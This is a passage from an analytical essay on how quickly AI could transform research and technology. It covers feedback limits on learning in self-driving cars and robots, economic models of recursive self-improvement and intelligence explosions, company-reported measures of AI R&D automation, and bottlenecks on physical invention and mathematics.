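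It's less clear how much of the 20 years went into gathering experience. For most of that time, AI was much worse at recognising objects and predicting what people would do, so progress may have depended on better AI as much as on more miles. By early 2023, Waymo already had data from tens of millions of miles on public roads and tens of billions in simulation. Simulated miles may have been a poor substitute for real ones, or Waymo's software may not yet have been able to learn enough from either.

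Waymo's results also suggest that later rounds of learning take less time. Its cars had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta after only 8.6 million driverless miles there, close to the 0.86 in Los Angeles after 67 million. Much of what the system had learned elsewhere evidently carried over to Atlanta, although changing cities is a far smaller step than moving from driving to nursing.

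### Ways around slow feedback

AI that learned more efficiently would need fewer examples, and people show that this is possible. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as much text. Nobody has measured how quickly AI is closing this gap. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that models need, but Villalobos and colleagues could not say how much of the reduction comes from using less data. Language models can already learn some tasks from a few examples in a prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their original essay, AI as Normal Technology, that this learning is "sample efficient", but only for a limited set of tasks.

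Cotra suggests that AI could learn how to learn in areas where practice is easy to get, such as games and code, and then need little practice elsewhere. The evidence so far is mixed. A founder of a company that builds AI training environments told Barber and Denain that training on mathematics doesn't carry over well to other abilities. AI companies are also paying for detailed copies of office software, which they would hardly need if practice on code were enough to teach office work. But they may be paying for small improvements to today's products, so their spending doesn't rule out that skills will carry over much better in future models.

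Simulation can supply dangerous situations that no one would stage on a real road. Plus (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, argues that road miles alone can't provide enough practice with rare cases. It trains AI drivers by having them interact with one another in simulation, then uses them to generate millions of cut-ins and near-misses. This is the company's own account of its method. A simulation is also only as good as its model of human behaviour. Simulated drivers that practise only with one another may become polite and cooperative, in which case the truck never meets the reckless drivers it most needs to practise with.

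Deployed copies can also gather experience in parallel. Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* (2019) described how Tesla's software monitored its customers' driving and compared their choices with those it would have made. Tesla said it could do this over many millions of miles a day, but Axios noted that it was unclear whether the data trained a car any better than other companies' more deliberate testing. Feedback is easier to use in software. The makers of the coding tool Cursor, for example, can turn their customers' work into training tasks.

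Running many copies of an AI in parallel helps it gather data on rare events. If something happens once in a million hours, a million copies will together encounter it about once an hour. But copies don't make slow results arrive sooner. If it takes two years to learn whether a business decision was right, a million copies still have to wait two years. Developers also can't deploy a million copies until people trust them not to do too much damage, which is why Waymo's mileage came so late. Others can also refuse to deal with AI agents. Amazon has blocked most of them from its site and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping tool.

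Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for work in which mistakes do serious damage or results take months to appear. It is much weaker for programming and AI research, where many results come back within hours and the work happens inside the company that trains the AI. Cotra worries that companies will use this internal work and simulations to build AI that can learn almost anything from a few examples, and only then deploy it in the rest of the economy. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about how today's AI learns to book travel and still be wrong about how soon strong AGI arrives.

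### Why robots lag behind mathematics and code

Mathematics and programming suit AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests in seconds, and it can run thousands of attempts at once. A failed attempt does no damage and can easily be restarted. AI can also learn from the vast amount of mathematics and code on the internet before it starts practising.

No comparable record exists for physical skills, such as how hard to grip an egg. To collect examples, an operator usually guides a robot through a task in real time, and then someone puts the objects back. A programming model can make 128 attempts at a task in parallel, but if folding a shirt takes two minutes, one robot needs more than four hours to make 128 attempts, not counting the time spent unfolding the shirts.

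To build DROID, a robot dataset released in 2024, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year collecting 76,000 demonstrations, which came to only 350 hours of robot activity. Companies have since collected far more. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI said that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate the dataset would double in about six months. The company also reported that performance improved predictably as the data grew, as it does for language models.

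Robots can also learn a task from data about other things. Physical Intelligence, another start-up, trained its 2025 model π0.5 on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing household tasks, but more than 97% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including different kinds of robots and the web. Robots running the model could then clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though they still made mistakes. This is some of the better evidence for Cotra's side, because it shows that learning can carry over to messy physical settings.

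Robots will probably need much more experience to become reliable. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles an hour, their driverless miles amount to about 13.6 million hours, or 50 times Generalist's dataset. A household robot's job is also harder in one respect, because it has to handle objects, while a car mostly has to avoid touching them. But robots that are good enough to sell could collect data while they work, as Waymo's cars do, and a mistake with a shirt does much less harm than a driving mistake at a junction.

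## Whether AI that does AI research makes progress accelerate

AI research happens mostly on computers and gives quick feedback, so AI may take it over before most other jobs. People who expect a fast transformation think progress will speed up dramatically once that happens.

The mathematician I. J. Good first argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow even if AI does all AI research, because improvements may get harder to find faster than the supply of AI researchers grows.

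### How better software produces more researchers

In this debate, *software* means everything that makes AI better apart from chips, including training algorithms, data and code. The feedback loop has three steps:

1. Researchers find a way to run an AI system with half the compute.
2. The developer can then run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has.
3. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement, which is usually harder to find than the last.

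Progress accelerates if a doubled workforce finds the next improvement sooner than the original workforce found the previous one. Economists analyse this with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, the growth rate of S is proportional to E^λ × S^(−β), where S is the efficiency of AI software and E is research effort.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers increase progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make only 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make half as much progress each time S doubles.

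Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort is proportional to S. Replacing E with S in the formula gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). This rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2. Each doubling of S then raises the growth rate by 41%, because 2^0.5 is 1.41. If the first doubling takes eight months, the next two take 5.7 and four months. If λ is 0.7 and β is 1, r is 0.7, and each doubling cuts the growth rate by 19%. If the first doubling again takes eight months, the next two take 9.8 and 12.1 months.

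Researchers can estimate r from past data, before AI does any of the work, because r is also the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The September paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The researchers calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

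These estimates come from a period when compute was also growing quickly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on having more chips. If so, r would be lower in a loop that runs on a fixed number of chips.

### Why progress can speed up even if r is below 1

The value of r determines whether progress keeps accelerating after AI has taken over research, but not how much progress speeds up during the transition, when AI could add a huge number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI takes about as much compute to run as today's systems. The leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

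If automation raises research effort 100-fold, then in the less favourable case, where λ is 0.7 and β is 1, progress immediately becomes about 25 times as fast (100^0.7). It then slows by 19% with each doubling of software efficiency. If efficiency had been doubling every eight months, the next ten doublings would take about 11 months instead of nearly seven years. Progress would still be about three times as fast at the end as before automation.

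In practice the change would be less abrupt, because companies automate research one task at a time and use up some of the easier improvements along the way. But an r below 1 doesn't guarantee a manageable pace. If r is 0.7, several years of software progress could still happen in one year.

Fast progress also doesn't prove that the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Self-amplification can also begin before any acceleration is visible. If companies share their improvements, the industry can become self-amplifying even when no single company is.

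### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could also improve the chips it runs on or build more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate the chance that each of these feedback loops would accelerate once AI had fully taken it over:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance it accelerates by itself | Chance together with the loops above it |
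|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Many months to fit out factories and print chips | About 65% | About 75% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 90% |

These odds leave out deliberate obstacles such as regulation, and also conflict, so the overall chances are lower.

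Acceleration is most likely in chip production, which is also the slowest loop. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so output grows at least as fast as input unless raw materials run short. Any improvement in the robots' design then makes output grow faster than input. In software, output may grow more slowly than input, because twice as many researchers may not find twice as many ideas.

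Chip technology shows that ideas can get harder to find without preventing acceleration. The semiconductor industry has needed more and more researchers to keep improving chips, but each doubling of its research inputs has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. That return would shrink if AI supplied the thinking but not the laboratories, or if chips came close to physical limits. Davidson and colleagues still think it would probably stay above one doubling.

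They expect AI to take over software first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies can collect their own training data. Training AI to design chips would be harder, because chip designers work for other companies and often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice. Chip production would probably come last, because it requires advanced robots. If the software loop stalls, an intelligence explosion could still happen later through chips. It would then be less sudden, and more countries would have some control over it, because the chip industry depends on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

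The software loop could also reach a limit. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute could grow by about 13 orders of magnitude through better software, six through better chip technology and five through making more chips on Earth. If capabilities keep improving with effective compute as they have so far, the software gains would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

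### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

The simple formula treats research as pure thought, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, which use a great deal of compute. By one estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a company had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might therefore be waiting for results.

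How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and experiments, meaning how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose the two inputs are equally important at the start, and the number of researchers then rises 100-fold while compute for experiments stays the same:

- With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about 30-fold. The extra researchers think harder about which experiments to run and learn more from each one.
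- With an elasticity of 1, output rises tenfold.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and no number of additional researchers could push it past double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from changes in their relative prices. Their two models gave opposite answers. In one, researchers and compute were good substitutes, so an intelligence explosion remained possible. In the other, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, each input was of little use without the other.

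Nobody knows which assumption is right. A training method that works on a small model may fail on one 1,000 times as large, so researchers may have to test it at nearly full size. But they can already predict some of a large model's results from very small experiments, and AI might find better ways to make these predictions.

Past progress also provides some evidence for the compute bottleneck. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many of the best ideas may therefore bring large gains only when developers also have much more compute. In that case, a burst of AI research on a fixed number of chips could produce excellent algorithms that nobody could yet fully use. But researchers may have looked for ideas that work on huge models because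 they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of improvement and find them.

AI companies could do a lot to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measuring how much progress each makes. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

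### The parts of research that AI can't do

AI could run into another bottleneck before it has fully automated research. The simple formula counts AI labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) gives this example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and finds the implication implausible.

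Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much of that work it does per chip. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but people still have to do the rest. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

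In his model, people move to the tasks that AI can't do, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold. If it can do 90% of them, the maximum is about 370-fold. The last few tasks therefore matter a great deal, but research can speed up before AI can do all of them.

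For progress to keep accelerating, the returns on efficiency and capability both have to exceed 1. Tadepalli puts the return on efficiency at 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and the return on capability at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). He ran the model many times with values drawn from the uncertainty in each input, and 49% of the runs produced an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't be used to tell whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

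His 49% is close to the 50% that Davidson and colleagues give for software, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates draw on a small set of studies of how quickly algorithms improve, and these studies disagree by up to a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, the chance of an explosion was 0% in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

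Other researchers doubt that AI will soon be able to do the tasks that matter most. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord, a philosopher, argues that writing code may not be what limits AI research. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and notice which conceptual problems are important. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the lower branches. The robot clears those branches quickly, and then the harvest depends on people with ladders again. A better robot reaches higher, so progress would come in bursts as new models appear.

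Such bursts can end even if AI remains excellent at its part of the job. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total cost. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects many small losses of this kind. He accepts that AI will become central to building AI, but he thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He argues that an explosion requires a closed loop in which each model brings larger improvements than the last and friction doesn't build up. He expects friction to undermine these conditions, because adding more agents and compute to a problem leads to more repetition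 and waste. In terms of the formula, he predicts a low λ. His argument is a good reason not to assume that a million AI researchers would achieve a thousand times as much as a thousand would. But r also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, so his argument doesn't show that r is below 1.

### How short each round can become

When r is above 1, the formula makes S infinite after a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the example where r is 2, the doublings take eight months, 5.7 months, four months and so on, and all of them together take about 27 months. Hardly anyone believes that S would literally become infinite, but the formula has encouraged people to think of an intelligence explosion as a curve that suddenly turns vertical.

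In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026), Ord shows that this result depends on the unrealistic assumption that each tiny improvement immediately starts contributing to the next. In reality, developers have to train a model before they can use it to develop its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*.

He proves that AI capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if two conditions hold. The rounds of improvement must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the improvements must add up to an unlimited amount. If the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years, and even adding the same fixed amount in each round would be enough. But if every round takes at least a day, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so capability stays finite no matter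 how much each round adds.

A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity but not very rapid growth. If the first round doubles capability, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by eight, growth is faster than exponential even though every round takes the same time. Ord thinks this kind of growth is more likely than a singularity. (He also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. His r exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases as λ/β.)

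The minimum could matter quite soon. In the earlier example with a 100-fold jump in research effort, software efficiency doubled ten times in 11 months. If each new model takes three months to train, only three rounds fit in that time, so each would have to make software about ten times as efficient to match that pace. Developers could shorten the rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or by making training itself more efficient. But Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these methods could shorten them.

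Ord describes one plausible scenario in which progress first speeds up as AI replaces people and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a new, much faster exponential rate, then eventually levels off as improvements run out. He stresses that this could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, a decade of progress would happen each year.

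His result also implies that a few years of data can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because whether growth leads to one depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

### What AI companies have measured

Most of the evidence about AI doing AI research comes from the companies that sell it. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company describes handing a growing share of AI development to its Claude models, but it adds that Claude can't yet design and build its own successor without help. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues collect the main figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported about themselves:

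- AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.
- The lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to running AI for coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

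These figures show how much the companies use AI, but they are poor measures of how much faster research has become. An AI system may write more lines of code than a person would to solve the same problem. Staff may also overestimate how much a tool helps them. A 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI made them slower, though it tested much weaker systems. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, much smaller than those Anthropic's staff reported.

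Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind the index. Even if those ratings are accurate, Claude may be leading the easiest quarter of the work, so the index doesn't show that research is a quarter faster.

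Anthropic compared the choices that Claude and human researchers made about how to proceed with AI research. Its Mythos Preview model made better choices than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is some evidence that AI can do more than write code, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and choosing a next step is easier than choosing a research programme.

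Leading models generally beat people who are given eight to 40 hours on benchmarks where the goal is to make a program or training process run better. They do much worse at working out why a complicated experiment went wrong. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. This pattern fits the apple-picking model, since a computer can easily measure whether a program is faster but can't easily check whether a diagnosis is correct.

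In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours.

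Outside researchers have done fewer tests, and the results are mixed. An automated system once produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, yet the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the test covered a whole research project, including the judgement that benchmarks with a clear score don't measure.

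### How far today's feedback is from sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues propose using such measurements to test for *self-sustaining acceleration*, which they define as acceleration that continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. They multiply the strengths of three links in the feedback loop: the effect of research effort on algorithms, of better algorithms on AI, and of better AI on research effort. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1.

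For the first link, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. For the second, they use Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to keep going, those seven points have to triple research effort. Each point, which is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, therefore has to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

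The third link is the hardest to measure. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4% per point. Research output also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because research requires more than engineers' labour.

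Other inputs could move the result in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so it would understate the current gain per point if that gain has been rising, as Cunningham and colleagues think it has.

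The calculation is therefore weak evidence either way. In a July note published by METR, where the lead author works, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" (METR, 2026). They found no overwhelming evidence that any particular bottleneck would stop the loop, and they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet made research productive enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

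These conclusions are compatible with Tadepalli's estimate of about 50%, because he asks whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it already does. Better data could make both answers more precise. Outsiders don't know, for example, how AI companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI.

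The models of Cunningham and colleagues also allow for a narrower kind of acceleration. AI could keep getting better at improving training algorithms, where a computer can score the results, while improving much less at work that is harder to check. Software progress would then speed up, but the effect on the rest of the economy would stay modest, at least until researchers found a way to apply the gains to other work. Acceleration could also happen even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. This route takes longer because it requires building chip factories and power plants.

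## How far more thinking speeds up invention

One AI system can improve another entirely within a data centre, but a new battery, drug or spacecraft has to be tested in the physical world, which takes materials, equipment and time. The time needed varies by technology, so Denain and Ho want forecasters to study particular technologies as closely as they study AI.

### Estimating how hard a technology is

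Denain and Ho propose a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. Their example is a self-replicating interstellar probe, which lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control.
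3. Work out how many years of development the technology would require under those assumptions, or how many resources.

Analysts can then vary the assumptions. If making the AI workers 100 times faster barely changes the date, something other than thinking is causing the delay.

Denain and Ho think most existing studies address other questions, despite objections that this work has already been done. Estimates of economic growth don't show when a particular invention will arrive, and fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, show only that physical things can multiply quickly. The closest match is *exploratory engineering*, working out from known physics how someone could build a machine that doesn't exist yet. Armstrong and Sandberg did this for interstellar probes, but such studies rarely specify what AI can do. Denain and Ho can think of only one public exception, Damon Binder's design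 for a solar power system built by robots.

Denain and Ho cite two past successes against another objection, that the future is too uncertain for such studies to be useful. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could fly fast enough for space travel if they burned liquid fuel. By his equation, a rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. Escaping Earth's gravity requires a speed of about 11.2 km/s. With an exhaust speed of 4 km/s, roughly what hydrogen and oxygen provide, a rocket has to start about 16 times as heavy as it ends. At 1 km/s, closer to what gunpowder provides, it would have to start about 73,000 times as heavy. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder without launching a rocket.

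The other example is Arthur C. Clarke, who worked out, about 19 years before the technology existed, how three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals almost worldwide.

Denain and Ho admit that they chose these examples to make their point, and that the record might look much worse if the failed attempts were visible too. The examples support only part of their method. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke showed that something was possible, but the third step is to estimate how long it would take, which is harder to work out from physics.

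People also object that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho suggest first analyzing what a billion AIs that match top human experts could do. If those could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, the analysis would at least show which further abilities AI would need to do it.

### The argument for a century of progress in a decade

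MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the most detailed numerical case that AI would greatly speed up technological progress as a whole. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI workers of a given ability that developers could run grows about 25-fold a year, because each year running them gets ten times cheaper and the compute available to run them grows 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

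They then ask how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. Allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, they estimate that it would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't set off a self-sustaining loop of software improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which they calculate would be enough for more than 300 years of progress.

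This calculation assumes that research consists only of thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold. They compare this with a conservative projection of a ten-billion-fold increase, but the figure in their own table is ten-million-fold, which matches fivefold annual growth for ten years. Even the smaller figure is 1,000 times the required increase.

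The margin helps only if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were 0.5, as in the least favourable example for AI research, even unlimited thinking would only double the rate of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect more than this. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. It could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Investors would also have a strong incentive to pay for more laboratories, and later for robots to work in them.

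They add that even with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, the world could get its century of progress from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation. This is a good defence of their claim about technology in general, but it is less help to someone who expects starships, which depend on progress in particular fields.

### Why each new idea takes more research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the growth produced by a given amount of research was falling sharply everywhere they looked, across various industries, products and firms. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate has therefore halved about every ten years.

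Judging by the same numbers, adding AI researchers could still produce a large burst of progress. If the number of chip researchers suddenly rose 100-fold, and chip research required only thinking, the next doubling would take about a week instead of two years. If research productivity kept falling at its historical rate, each further doubling would take about 15% longer than the one before. The researchers would get through 20 doublings, or 40 years of Moore's law, in about two years. By then a doubling would take nearly four months, and progress would keep slowing unless the number of researchers kept growing.

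The real burst would be smaller because researchers would duplicate some of one another's work, chips might reach physical limits, and factories would have to make and test each new design. But the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself prevent decades of progress in a few years.

Economists also dispute how to measure the decline. In an OECD example, American corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year from 1980 to 2008, while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth, which falls when the same 1.5 bushels is added to a larger harvest. Some of their critics argue that ideas aren't getting harder to find if the same effort keeps adding the same amount. For a technology that has to improve a millionfold, percentages matter more, because fixed steps would take far too long.

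On either measure, more researchers would produce more ideas for better corn. They would still have to wait for the corn to grow.

### What limits very intelligent AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks how much a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could achieve. He imagines millions of AI workers, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks economists should study the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much more a project would achieve if the people or machines working on it were smarter. He lists five things that limit those returns:

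- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measurement grow quickly, so even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can.
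- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments can delay technology that works, as has happened with nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation requires a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by using cells in a dish to learn things that once required experiments on live animals. He predicts that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years.

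Amodei's main reason is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. Many of them seem to have needed ingenuity more than equipment. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei believes hundreds more such discoveries could be made if someone made the right connections. Hindsight may exaggerate this, since an old finding's importance is easy to see once someone has used it.

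He is very sceptical that AI could bring 100 years of progress in one year. Experiments and new equipment take time, and researchers have to repeat the cycle to learn what they can't deduce. He also thinks that uploading a human brain to a computer is probably more than five to ten years away even with powerful AI. That is much slower than Cotra's year or two for comparably exotic technologies.

Others think Amodei is too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts that anyone could be confident there is no way to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. Another argues that human-like robots could make physical experiments at least ten times as fast as those done by human hands. Robots could remove the waiting between steps, but they wouldn't make cells divide faster.

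### A ten-year project with faster thinking

Suppose an invention takes ten years, made up of six years of thinking and four one-year experiments that nobody can hurry. The table shows what happens as AI improves each part in turn:

| Change | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI thinks 100 times faster | 22 days | 4 years | 4.06 years |
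| Better theory also makes half of the experiments unnecessary | 22 days | 2 years | 2.06 years |
| The remaining experiments also run at the same time | 22 days | 1 year | 1.06 years |

If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the whole project becomes only about two and a half times faster. Another tenfold increase in thinking speed would save just 20 days, while a theory good enough to halve the experiments would save two years. At that point, AI gains far more from choosing better experiments than from thinking faster. In a small example of this, Tsiolkovsky's calculation spared later engineers from trying to reach space with gunpowder.

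Running experiments in parallel is easy if none depends on another's result. If each result determines which experiment comes next, a team can still work in parallel by running every experiment it might need. With four stages and three possible results at each, that means 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 experiments instead of four. If each experiment takes a year, the project finishes three years sooner. This doesn't work if the second experiment uses a material that the first one has to produce.

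Many technologies also depend on a series of inventions. If a spacecraft required five such projects, each building on the last, faster thinking alone would cut the total time from 50 years to about 20, and all three improvements together would cut it to a little over five. To finish in two years, AI would have to complete each project, including its experiments, in less than five months.

If projects are independent, AI could work on 1,000 of them at once and finish them all in about four years, given enough laboratories. This is how Amodei can be open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years while doubting that 100 years of progress could fit into one year.

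### Mathematics without laboratories

Mathematicians need no laboratories, and software can check their proofs, so more thinking should help mathematics more than almost any other field. AI made very fast progress in mathematics in 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in May, OpenAI announced that a language model had for the first time resolved a fairly well-known problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Six months later, AI had helped with some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

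In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is to determine whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down, with speeds growing without limit. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, or about a century of non-stop work for one agent. Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

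A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Many but not all of the proofs have Lean versions.

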